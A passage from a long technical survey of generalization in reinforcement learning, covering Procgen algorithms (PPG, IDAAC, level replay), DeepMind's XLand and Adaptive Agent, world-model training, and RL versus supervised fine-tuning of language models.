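The number β sets how strictly the old policy is preserved. The policy network learns useful features from value prediction without having to be trained on both objectives at every update.

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) separates policy training from value training, so researchers can train each for a different length of time. One pass over each batch of play was enough for the policy, while the value function benefited from about six more passes in the auxiliary phase. PPO works best with three passes for both, apparently because its value estimate would otherwise get too little training. PPG learned significantly faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game.

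OpenAI presented PPG's improvement as a gain in sample efficiency. Its experiments ran for 100 million timesteps on an unlimited supply of levels, so they could not show whether PPG overfits less. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) nevertheless credits PPG with much better generalization. PPG may not remove the cause of poor generalization that Raileanu and Fergus describe, because its auxiliary phase still trains the policy network to predict values. They found that PPG's value estimates followed much the same straight line as PPO's.

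The IDAAC algorithm uses a separate network to estimate the value and trains the policy network to predict the advantage of each action instead. The advantage is how much better an action turns out than the agent's usual play from that point. Moving right on the first screen of Ninja has about the same advantage whether the level is long or short, so predicting it depends less on recognizing the level.

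IDAAC also tries to remove information about time from the policy network's features. A small extra network, the discriminator, takes the features for two moments from one episode and predicts which came first. Training pushes the policy network towards features on which the discriminator does no better than chance. An agent with such features cannot use them to track how many timesteps remain in a level it was trained on.

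On average over the sixteen games, predicting the advantage accounted for nearly all of the improvement over PPO. With PPO's score on new levels set to 100, the version without the discriminator scored 162.3 and the full algorithm 163.7, with a standard deviation of about 6. Raileanu and Fergus also tested a version that had a separate value network but whose policy network still predicted the value. It did substantially worse than the version that predicted the advantage in most of the games, on both training and new levels, and about the same in CaveFlyer and Maze. This is the most direct evidence for their explanation, though part of the difference may come from faster learning. They also admit they have no firm theoretical argument for why the advantage works better.

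### Choosing the next level

PPO normally picks its next training level at random. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) changed only how that level is chosen. After each episode, the method scores the level by the average absolute difference, across all timesteps, between the return the network had predicted and the return it estimates afterwards.

score = (1/T) × Σ |estimated return − predicted return|

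The score is low for levels the agent always completes or always fails, because their outcomes are predictable. It is highest for levels the agent completes some of the time, which are probably those it can learn most from. The method ranks the levels by score and favours those at the top. With the settings used for Procgen, the first-ranked level is about a thousand times as likely to be chosen by score as the second. As the agent masters that level, its score usually falls and another level takes its place. The method chooses one replay in ten by how long ago the agent last played the level, because the agent has changed since the old scores were calculated.

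In two sets of puzzle mazes with known difficulty, the method moved gradually from easy levels to hard ones without being told their difficulty. It thus deliberately produced the curriculum effect that OpenAI had suspected in Procgen. In one set, an agent trained with the method on 6,000 levels did better on new mazes than an agent trained on levels drawn at random from about 4 billion.

Prioritized Level Replay's average score on new Procgen levels was 28 percent higher than PPO's, with significant gains in ten of the sixteen games. UCB-DrAC, which trains the network to respond the same way to altered versions of an image, scored 30 percent higher than PPO on its own and 76 percent higher when Jiang and colleagues combined it with level replay. On the hard setting, the gains over PPO were 35 percent for level replay and 83 percent for the combination.

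Gains do not always add up like this. *Syllabus* (2024) reports that adding level replay to PPG in ten Procgen games worked less well than choosing levels at random when PPG used its default settings. With more training of the value estimate, level replay only matched random choice. Level replay ranks levels by errors in that estimate, so it ranks them badly when the estimate is poorly trained.

### Four algorithms on the same 200 levels

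Raileanu and Fergus ran these algorithms under the same protocol, with 200 training levels on the easy setting, 25 million timesteps and ten runs each. The table shows raw returns for eight of the games, first on the training levels and then on new levels. For Prioritized Level Replay, it shows only the returns on new levels.

| Game | PPO | Level replay | PPG | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 / 3.7 | 10.9 | 19.9 / 11.2 | 21.8 / 18.5 |
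| Climber | 6.9 / 5.6 | 6.3 | 10.2 / 2.8 | 10.2 / 8.3 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 / 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.9 / 8.9 | 9.8 / 9.4 |
| Heist | 7.1 / 2.5 | 2.9 | 7.4 / 2.8 | 4.5 / 3.5 |
| Jumper | 8.3 / 5.9 | 5.8 | 8.7 / 5.9 | 8.7 / 6.3 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 / 5.1 | 6.4 / 5.6 |
| Plunder | 6.1 / 5.2 | 8.7 | 16.4 / 14.3 | 24.6 / 23.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 / 24.9 | 27.9 | 49.6 / 47.2 | 38.6 / 37.0 |

In Plunder and StarPilot, PPO played new levels almost as well as the training levels and was mediocre at both, so overfitting had never been the main problem. PPG and IDAAC improved both scores by similar amounts because they learned faster. Faster learning can even hurt performance on new levels. In Climber, PPG did much better than PPO on the training levels but half as well on new ones.

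BigFish shows the clearest improvement in generalization. PPO kept only 40 percent of its training score on new levels, while PPG kept 56 percent and IDAAC 85 percent. In Maze, IDAAC narrowed the gap from 3.6 points to 0.8, but only because the agent got worse at its training levels. Its test score barely changed. Lower training scores also account for more than two thirds of the narrowing in Heist.

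Averages over the Procgen suite hide large differences between games. On new levels, IDAAC scored five times as high as PPO in BigFish and four and a half times as high in Plunder, but its average gain in the other fourteen games was about a third.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Jesson and Jiang (2024) report the highest clearly documented average on this protocol in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*. They started from VSOP, an algorithm that switches off random parts of its network during play, so that its behaviour varies more where its estimates are less certain. They gave the network the last 16 images instead of one, processed them with filters that span time as well as space, and doubled the number of channels. These changes raised the mean normalized return on new levels from 0.42 to 0.64, where 1 is roughly the best possible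 score.

Some of that gain presumably comes from seeing movement, which a single image does not show. OpenAI had already found in 2019 that larger networks learn faster and generalize better. But when Jesson and Jiang gave PPO the extra images and the new filters, it did not improve in the same way and got worse in some games. They suspect that PPO does not explore enough to collect the data a better network could use. They reported scores only on new levels, so their results do not show how much of the advance came from faster learning.

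Google DeepMind used machine learning to discover the learning algorithm itself. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a network that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how to update the agent. They trained many agents with this shared rule, each in its own environment, and repeatedly adjusted the rule to improve the agents' performance. They discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and then used it, unchanged, to train agents on Procgen, which had played no part in its discovery. They report that the discovered rules match or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that the rules improve with more varied environments. Their second version, Disco103, had Procgen among its training environments, so its scores there are not a test on unfamiliar games.

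DiscoRL shows that a learning rule can carry over from one collection of games to another, a kind of transfer OpenAI's benchmarks never tested. The agents still learned each Procgen game from their own experience, so a strong result is evidence of better learning but little evidence of how well an agent trained on 200 levels would do on a new one.

It is hard to tell whether anyone has since beaten 0.64, because researchers score their agents in different ways. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) both train on 200 easy levels and test on other levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also trains on 200 levels, but half of them are hard, and it reports scores on those same levels, so its scores measure learning and are not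 comparable with test scores.

Even scores from the standard protocol can differ in what they measure. Keshari found that six of eleven Procgen programs report a running average collected while the agent is still changing, so the score doesn't describe any single policy. The choice of test levels can also affect the result. When Keshari compared two networks on new Heist levels, the difference was statistically significant with one random selection of levels but clearly not with another.

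The best agents score 0.64 on new levels after 25 million timesteps of training, still about a third short of the maximum. The shortfall is largest in games that require navigation. In Jumper, IDAAC scored 8.7 out of 10 on its training levels and 6.3 on new ones. In Heist, level replay combined with UCB-DrAC scored 4.9 out of 10, the best result among these methods, while random play earns about 3. When Keshari extended plain PPO's training on Heist from 8 million to 25 million timesteps and ran more games in parallel, returns on the 200 training levels rose by more than half, but returns on new ones barely changed.

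## Training on far more environments, 2019–2026

Better algorithms narrowed the gap between agents' performance on training and test levels in Procgen but did not close it. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI and DeepMind also tried to reduce overfitting by training agents on far more varied tasks. DeepMind's agents learned to play games they had never practised, but they failed at tasks that required something missing from their training. Critics also doubt that anyone could afford to extend the method to real settings.

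### A simulator that widens its own range

In October 2019, two months before Procgen, OpenAI presented a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained its policy with PPO entirely in simulation. No simulator matches a real hand exactly, so they varied the simulated physics widely enough that the real hand might be one more variation. Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts from a single environment based on measurements of the robot. Each quantity that can vary, such as friction or the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit, and each episode uses a random value between them. Occasionally, the program sets one quantity to one of its limits and counts how many goals the policy achieves. It then widens the range at that limit if the average count is high enough, or narrows it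 if the average is too low. The simulator therefore becomes more varied as the policy improves. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from about 60 to 140 percent of its real strength.

The researchers tested the real hand on a sequence of 43 turns and flips, as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. Over ten trials, a policy trained with limits set manually averaged 1.8 successful steps, while one trained for the same amount with the automatic method averaged 3.8. After months of further training on more computers, the average reached 26.8, and the hand completed the full sequence in two of ten trials. Ordinary software computed which turns to make, so the network only had to learn how to carry them out.

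Akkaya and colleagues suspected that a network with a memory would learn to adapt if its training was too varied to memorize. In simulation, the policy's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory. It was evidently learning about the particular cube and hand as it went. But all this variety was within one task, and the researchers never gave the policy an unfamiliar kind of goal.

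### XLand: new games as well as new levels

DeepMind varied the goals too. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe XLand, a simulated 3D space with ramps, raised floors and loose objects, which the agent views from the position of its own character. A program builds each task from three parts:

- a world, meaning the layout and the starting positions of objects and players
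- a game, meaning a goal for each player
- the policies of the other players, which may stand still, act at random or come from earlier agents

Goals are combinations of simple conditions, such as holding a yellow sphere or being near a black pyramid. They take the form

goal = (A and B) or (C and D and E) or …

The agent earns 1 point for every timestep in which all the conditions in at least one bracket are true. Episodes last 900 timesteps, or two minutes, so the return cannot exceed 900. In hide and seek, the seeker's only condition is to have the hider in view, and the hider's is to stay out of the seeker's view. The program can produce more than 10³⁷ different two-player games by choosing from about 200 conditions and combining them in up to three brackets of three. The agent receives its own goal as an input but not its reward, so it has to recognize from the image whether it has succeeded.

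Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything. To find tasks that the agent can already do in part, the program tests each one before using it for training. The agent plays the task ten times, and a player that acts at random plays it another ten. The program accepts the task only if the agent seldom gets a high score but usually does better than the random player, and the random player does badly.

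DeepMind trained a group of agents at once, each with its own thresholds for accepting tasks. Occasionally, it replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. It repeated this for five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, DeepMind also encouraged exploration by giving an agent a point for achieving its goal, another for then undoing it, and so on.

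Selecting the tasks was essential. Without it, the score that agents reached or exceeded on nine tasks out of ten fell by about 65 percent. Agents that started from random weights with neither task selection nor the altered reward learned nothing useful. An enormous supply of tasks was of little use to agents that could not yet do any of them, which fits OpenAI's view that agents in Procgen learned from the easy levels first.

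According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion timesteps on 3.4 million different tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. That is a thousand times as many timesteps as in a standard Procgen run, and 340 times as many tasks as the 10,000 levels that some Procgen games required. An agent played each task about 65 times on average, so it had much less opportunity to memorize than a CoinRun agent that played each of its levels thousands of times.

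### How well the XLand agents did on new tasks

Stooke and colleagues tested the agents zero-shot on 11,746 generated tasks, using games and worlds held out of training. The final agent earned some reward in 95 percent of these tasks. The rest were impossible even for a person, most of them because they required the agent to make an uncooperative player hold an object or stand on a certain floor.

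Earning some reward is a low standard, since it takes only one successful timestep out of 900. The researchers also compared the agent's score in each game with an estimate of the best possible score, based on the agents they had already trained. By this measure, the final agent's median was 112 percent, and it reached at least 82 percent on nine tasks out of ten. A score above 100 percent shows only that the agent beat the earlier ones, not how close it came to perfect play or to a human player.

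A further 42 hand-designed tasks, including hide and seek and capture the flag, were a harder test because many of them differed from anything the generator was likely to produce. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900. In one task it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. This was probably more trial and error than planning, but the agent did recognize that the slab was useful once it had landed there.

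Stooke and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent on a selection of the hand-designed tasks. It earned 39 percent of the maximum reward zero-shot and 77 percent after 100 million more timesteps on each task. Agents trained from scratch for the same time averaged 9 percent and never earned any reward on most of the tasks. Earlier training had made much less difference in the Sonic benchmark, so XLand is much better evidence that an RL agent can learn things that help with new games. But 100 million timesteps is a lot of practice, equal to five months of continuous play at XLand's speed, although the computers got through it in half an hour.

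The remaining failures mostly involved situations that the generator never produced. In some hand-designed worlds, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm with no way out. Every pit in its training worlds had a way out, so it fell in and got stuck. It also failed when it needed several ramps to climb several floors. In another task, the other player followed the agent around, and the agent had to lead it to a particular floor. The agent never discovered this strategy on its own, but it learned it after fine-tuning.

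These failures resemble the overfitting to the level generator that Justesen and colleagues found in Frogs. XLand's generator is much richer, so its agents could handle far more, but they could still overfit to it and fail on what it left out. Every task also had the same physics, controls and small set of shapes and colours. An agent that can play a new XLand game has therefore transferred its skill to a game with different goals, but not to one with different mechanics.

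### Adaptive Agent and the comparison with people

DeepMind's next system varied some of the mechanics and gave the agent a few attempts to work them out. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand that make some objects vanish and others appear. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube might take their place. The agent may know all, some or none of a task's rules.

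In one hand-designed task, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. Under two hidden rules, one pair of objects produces the cube when brought together, and another pair destroys the objects needed to make it. Even a perfect player could fail on the first attempt, so a zero-shot score would not be a fair measure of ability here.

Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory of earlier trials. During training, the agent had one to six trials at each task, and RL adjusted its weights to make good use of those trials. In the test, the weights stayed fixed, and the agent could improve only by remembering what it had tried. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning because the agent uses RL to learn how to learn within a task.

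The researchers combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games into a pool of 25 billion tasks. They chose tasks from it with a version of Prioritized Level Replay that counted only the agent's prediction errors in the last trial, since large errors in earlier trials may just mean the agent is still exploring. The agent did far better when trained on tasks chosen this way than on tasks chosen at random.

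Bauer and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 new generated tasks, with up to 13 trials on each. It scored higher with more trials on more than 80 percent of the tasks. In the black cube task, it used the first trials to test combinations and the later ones to repeat the successful combination faster. After eight trials, it did almost as well as a copy that had trained on the test tasks.

The researchers compared the agent with 100 human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. The players first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and rules. They then had one, two, three, five or eight trials at each test task, lasting a little over five minutes at most. Median scores rose with the number of trials for both the players and the agent, and on most tasks the agent improved at least as steeply. The players reported that the game lagged, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers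 also compared the players and the agent with their own best results. The agent's rate of improvement is therefore a better basis for comparison with people than its absolute score.

Another reason for some caution is that the researchers chose the settings for their best agent based on how well agents adapted to the hand-designed tasks. The agent never trained on those tasks, but the researchers had used them to tune it. They did little tuning, so the resulting advantage may have been small.

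The agent adapted to new tasks as quickly as people did, but it took far longer to learn XLand. Before the test it had trained for 100 billion timesteps, equivalent to more than 400 years of play, while the human players had 23 practice tasks and whatever they knew from ordinary life. Adaptive Agent shows that an agent can accumulate prior knowledge by RL, one of the remedies Dubey and colleagues had proposed, at least within one simulated world, but that doing so takes an enormous amount of practice.

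The agent could not solve some tasks that people found easy. In one called Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks. Human demonstrations helped the agent greatly on some tasks but could not make up for skills its training had not covered. The agent also solved a few tasks that people could not, probably because the controls were too difficult for them.

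### Two hundred million tasks were not enough

Bauer and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, as OpenAI had varied the number of levels in CoinRun. They compared the full pool with a smaller one of 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. Agents trained on the full pool did better on new tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger of the two networks. The researchers took this as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting the smaller pool.

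The 200 million tasks are less varied than their number suggests, because each world appears in 50,000 of them and each game in 4,000. The pool was still much larger than any set of Procgen levels, yet it limited what the agents learned. An agent seems to need more environments as the range of things it has to do grows, and no one has found a number that would be enough in general.

The results also bear on the suggestion that RL agents generalized badly in 2019 because their networks were too small. Adaptive Agent's network had 353 million weights, more than 500 times as many as the standard Procgen network, and larger versions adapted better to new tasks. But in an experiment with cooperative tasks, a large network trained from random weights did much worse than a smaller one, and overtook it only when it spent its first 4 billion timesteps imitating an already trained agent. The type of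 network mattered too, since a simple recurrent network, without the attention mechanism that language models use, could not adapt to these tasks.

### The cost of building the worlds

All three systems needed far more practice than any person could get in a lifetime. The table converts timesteps into years of play at the speed of the simulated world. TPUs are Google's chips for machine learning.

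| System | What varied in training | Practice | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Physics of one task | About 13,000 years | 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, for several months |
| XLand, final generation | 3.4 million tasks | About 850 years | 8 TPUs for each agent |
| Adaptive Agent | A pool of 25 billion tasks | About 420 years | 64 TPUs for four weeks, after a week to train the agent it first imitated |

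A large company could afford the computers, but a researcher who had worked on Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated tasks for studying safe exploration, raised a more serious objection in an online discussion of XLand. The researcher expected that extending the method to real settings would be prohibitively expensive, because people would have to keep making the simulated worlds more realistic, and RL agents are very good at finding and exploiting errors in simulated physics. Even for self-driving cars, a narrow application, large teams had needed years to build simulators good enough for training. The researcher also thought it wasteful for an agent to learn everything about the world from scratch, and suggested giving it a pretrained language model and stating its goals in ordinary language.

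OpenAI did not try to reproduce the cube's physics precisely when training the robot hand, and the policy still worked on a real cube some of the time, so variety in training can partly make up for a lack of realism. But the policy learned only one manual skill and succeeded in two of ten hard trials. The method was also sensitive to changes in the equipment. When Akkaya and colleagues reran an older policy for turning a block, trained with manually chosen limits, it averaged 4.0 successes in a row, compared with 18.8 when first published. They attributed the decline to changes they had since made to the hand and the simulator.

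XLand avoided the problem of realism because nobody needed its agents to work anywhere else. Its generator could also produce each additional task with almost no extra effort. The hard part is deciding what the generator should be able to produce, and the chasms and the Spacer Tool task show what happens when designers leave something out. A generator for office work or household tasks would have to include a very large number of things.

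### Worlds generated by a neural network

A possible answer is to have a neural network generate the worlds, so nobody has to program their contents. A world model is a network that predicts what happens next in an environment, given the agent's actions. In August 2025, DeepMind announced Genie 3, a world model that creates a 3D scene from a written description and generates each new image as a user or an agent moves through it. The scenes stay consistent for a few minutes, about as long as an XLand episode. A user can create a kitchen by describing it in a sentence, which could save a programmer days of building one in a simulator.

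This reduces design work but requires more computation. Genie 3 produces 24 images a second, while each XLand agent trained on about 50,000 timesteps a second. Matching that rate for one agent would take about 2,000 copies of Genie 3 running at once. A generated world also has no built-in score, so something else must judge whether the agent has succeeded. Agents that exploit errors in programmed physics could presumably exploit a world model's errors too.

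The best-known test of the idea used DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games and other virtual worlds. DeepMind reported in November 2025 that SIMA 2 could act sensibly in worlds newly generated by Genie 3 and could improve by practising in them. Gemini, Google's pretrained model, suggested the tasks and estimated how well the agent had done. This is early evidence that agents can be trained as well as tested in generated worlds, and that a pretrained model can do some of the work of writing rewards.

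In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play many games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from the image alone as "hard mode". He was open-minded about whether the agent's skills would be useful for robots, and said the real world was "both harder and easier than video games".

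SIMA 2 does not test whether an agent could learn all this from scratch, because it is built on Gemini and begins with a great deal of knowledge about objects, instructions and games. The robot hand's policy, the XLand agents and Adaptive Agent, by contrast, learned only from simulated experience or from other agents trained that way. SIMA 2 is closer to what the Safety Gym researcher had recommended, an agent that gets its prior knowledge from a pretrained model and practices in the generated worlds.

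## Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models, 2024–2026

SIMA 2 combined a pretrained model with RL, which was by then the usual way to build a leading AI system. In the most common form, the language model itself is the policy. It receives a problem, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, which a program checks. Training rewards correct answers and makes the reasoning that led to them more likely. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind. Researchers can use such systems to study whether game agents overfitted because they learned by RL or because they started without pretraining.

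### Yao's argument for prior knowledge

In *The Second Half*, an essay from April 2025, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that RL "finally generalizes" and blamed its earlier failure to do so on a lack of prior knowledge. He divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and prior knowledge, which he calls priors. For decades researchers worked on algorithms and gave little thought to the other two. OpenAI then concentrated on environments, with Gym, World of Bits and Universe. Yao calls this a good plan that did not entirely work. RL succeeded at Dota 2 and with the robot hand, but agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another, and OpenAI never came close to solving web navigation. It became clear only after GPT-2 or GPT-3 that the missing part was prior knowledge, which could come from text.

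Like Schulman, Yao cites failed transfer as a flaw in the early plan. But he joined OpenAI years after those projects, so he was interpreting their history rather than recalling it.

Pretraining alone was not enough. In 2019, Yao built an agent for text adventure games with GPT-2. It needed millions of steps of RL to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to new games. People do much better on a first attempt, and Yao thought this was because they can reason before they act. A player might reason that the dungeon is dangerous, so they need a weapon, and since none is in sight they should look in the locked chests. He concluded that thinking should be one of the actions an agent can choose, like opening a chest.

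In classical RL theory, this ought to make learning harder, because thinking changes nothing in the game and the number of possible thoughts is unlimited. Yao compares it to choosing between boxes, one of which contains $1 million. An agent that picks at random from n boxes can expect

$1,000,000 / n

The expected payoff is $500,000 with two boxes and approaches zero as the number of empty boxes grows. But a pretrained model has learned from text which thoughts tend to be useful, so it does not choose them at random. Many of these thoughts are useful in more than one game. Yao admits that he cannot fully explain why this works so well.

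Yao's evidence is that one "recipe" can handle programming, olympiad mathematics, creative writing and using a mouse and keyboard. This is partly a claim about a training method, like the claim Rainbow's Atari scores supported. A method can work in many domains and still produce models that are good only at what they practised. Yao's case is stronger than Rainbow's because a single model can now do many of these tasks, but it needs experiments that test a model on tasks that were not in its RL training.

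### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton tell a similar history but draw a different lesson from it. They write that game agents did not progress from simulations with one exact reward to real problems with many vague ones. Language models could do far more, so researchers largely abandoned learning from experience. In doing so, they gave up an agent's ability to discover things people do not know, as AlphaZero had done in chess and Go.

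Silver and Sutton expect progress from human data to slow, because models have used up most of the best material and imitation cannot go beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn over years from one continuous stream of experience. Rewards would come from measurable results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks, instead of a rater's opinion. A network would combine these measurements according to what the user asked for.

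This would answer part of the objection that useful tasks have no ready-made reward, though someone would still have to decide which measurements represent "improve my fitness". It does less to show that an agent can start from scratch, because one of their main examples, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 proofs derived from human work before generating 100 million more itself.

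Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to attempt the more radical version. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, describes its approach as RL with no pretraining and no human data.

The most direct argument against pretraining on text comes from Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, which appeared at the ICML conference as *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They suspect that a model which learns to predict text picks up superficial patterns, and that later RL cannot fully correct this. To test this in a simpler setting, they trained agents to play Go on a 9 by 9 board. One agent learned by RL from scratch. Others first imitated the games of 100 top players and then trained with RL, with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. Developers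 of language models often use the same kind of penalty, because without it a model can start producing gibberish that scores well.

| Opponent | Games won by the agent trained from scratch (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100 |
| Imitation, then RL with a weaker penalty | 66 |
| Imitation, then RL with a stronger penalty | 92 |

Human examples therefore held the agents back, and more so when the penalty kept them closer to those examples. Han and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could become equally good. The experiment also measures skill at one game, not transfer to another.

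Nichol had won the Obstacle Tower contest with a very similar penalty, so imitation evidently helps in some games. One likely reason for the difference is that every game of Go has a winner, which gives an agent playing against itself a reward to learn from immediately. An untrained agent in the tower may never find its first key. Writing text is much more like the tower. With a vocabulary of about 40,000 words and word fragments, the chance of producing one particular ten-token answer at random is

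1 / 40,000¹⁰ ≈ 1 / 10⁴⁶

Han and colleagues agree that RL from scratch on ordinary language is infeasible. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, such as logic games with random rules, and gradually moving to a larger vocabulary. They leave open which tasks would teach general reasoning and how to transfer it to language. They also concede that badly designed tasks might be too narrow to transfer, a problem that designers of level generators also face.

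### RL and supervised fine-tuning

Several researchers have asked whether training a pretrained model further with RL generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on worked examples. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared the two methods using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. For RL, it used PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used in CoinRun.

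Their first task was a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, the instructions gave them values of 11, 12 and 13. The second task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. To test changes in appearance, the researchers also trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it in New York and tested it in other cities.

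Both methods started from the same model, which had already undergone some supervised fine-tuning, and used equal amounts of computation. The table shows the percentage of correct results under the changed conditions. For the new direction words, this is the percentage of correct individual steps instead of whole routes.

| Test | Before | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
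| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Streets as text, new direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Streets as images, new direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Streets as images, other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

On all six tests, RL raised the model's score and supervised fine-tuning lowered it. The gains from RL varied widely. The model's score in unfamiliar cities more than quadrupled, but it still failed about 85 percent of the card problems with new values.

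The card game has the same kind of ambiguity as CoinRun with its fixed coin. In training, a model could do equally well by learning that a king is worth 10 or by reading its value in the instructions. Pretraining had presumably given the model some tendency to follow instructions. RL seems to have preserved that tendency, while copying worked examples seems to have weakened it.

The results of RL also depended on the model it started from. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning, every RL run on the card game failed, because the model rambled and the checking program could not find an answer to reward. When they started with a model that had already overfitted to the worked examples, RL could not restore its performance under the new rule. RL also helped more when the model had more chances to try again after feedback on a wrong answer. It raised the score under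 the new card values by 6 points with ten attempts, but by only half a point with one. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should use its mistakes to rule out possibilities.

Han and colleagues found a similar difference in a smaller experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to pick which of several vectors was perpendicular to a given one. Before fine-tuning, it scored 88 percent on the training problems and 89 percent on new ones. RL alone raised these scores to 94 and 93 percent. Supervised fine-tuning followed by RL gave 100 percent on the training problems but 80 percent on new ones. The researchers treat this comparison as a substitute for testing pretraining itself, but both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the result is better evidence for RL after pretraining than for replacing pretraining with RL.

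RL may generalize better than supervised fine-tuning partly because of the examples it trains on. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. It also cites earlier evidence that small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's output can match or beat models trained by RL. If the data are part of the cause, trial and error is only one way to get training data that help models generalize.

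These experiments show that RL need not cause overfitting in a pretrained model. None of them included a randomly initialized network, so they do not measure how much pretraining contributed to this result.

### Puzzle generators and transfer between subjects

OpenAI's method of generating levels from seeds is also used to train language models. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 100 programs that generate problems in algebra, logic, geometry, games and other subjects, and check the answers. The supply of problems is practically unlimited, like the supply of levels in Procgen. Researchers can also adjust each generator's difficulty, which makes it easier to find out which problems a model cannot solve.

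Stojanovski and colleagues also tested transfer between subjects, which Procgen's standard tests do not include. They used RL to train a pretrained model with 3 billion weights on one category of problems, then tested it on other categories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some pairs of training and test categories. In the ARC puzzles, which come from a reasoning test introduced in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other.

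| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Games | ARC puzzles | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Training on games improved the model's algebra scores considerably, but training on algebra or logic did little to improve its game scores, and two kinds of training slightly lowered its scores on ARC puzzles. A two-point drop is small, especially for a model that could solve hardly any of these puzzles before training. Training rewarded the model for putting its answers in the right format, so some of the large gains may have come from the checking program being able to read more of its answers.

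Transfer within a category was modest. On a kind of problem the model had not been trained on, its score rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. Each test used 50 problems, so 2 points is one problem. Training on generated mathematics problems raised this model's score on MATH, an established test of competition mathematics, from 48.5 to 58.2 percent. A model of similar size from another developer improved by only 1.1 points, about the size of the standard error.

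Stojanovski and colleagues also reproduced the benefit of starting with easy levels. They trained a model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones once it succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. It learned faster than a model given words of every length from the start and ended up better even on the longest words.

*TRON* (2026) is a later, larger collection, with 520 generators of visual reasoning problems that become harder as the model improves. *Reasoning Core* (2026) cites Procgen as a forerunner but uses generated problems mainly for supervised training, with worked answers instead of rewards. Varied training problems may therefore be useful in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

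### The market in training environments

Developers must still build environments to train pretrained models with RL. To learn accounting or customer service this way, a model needs a simulated office, a set of tasks and a way to check the results. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year, which suggests that the company did not expect its models to learn these tasks from text alone. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes RL as an old technique that has finally worked for general-purpose systems and needs different infrastructure.

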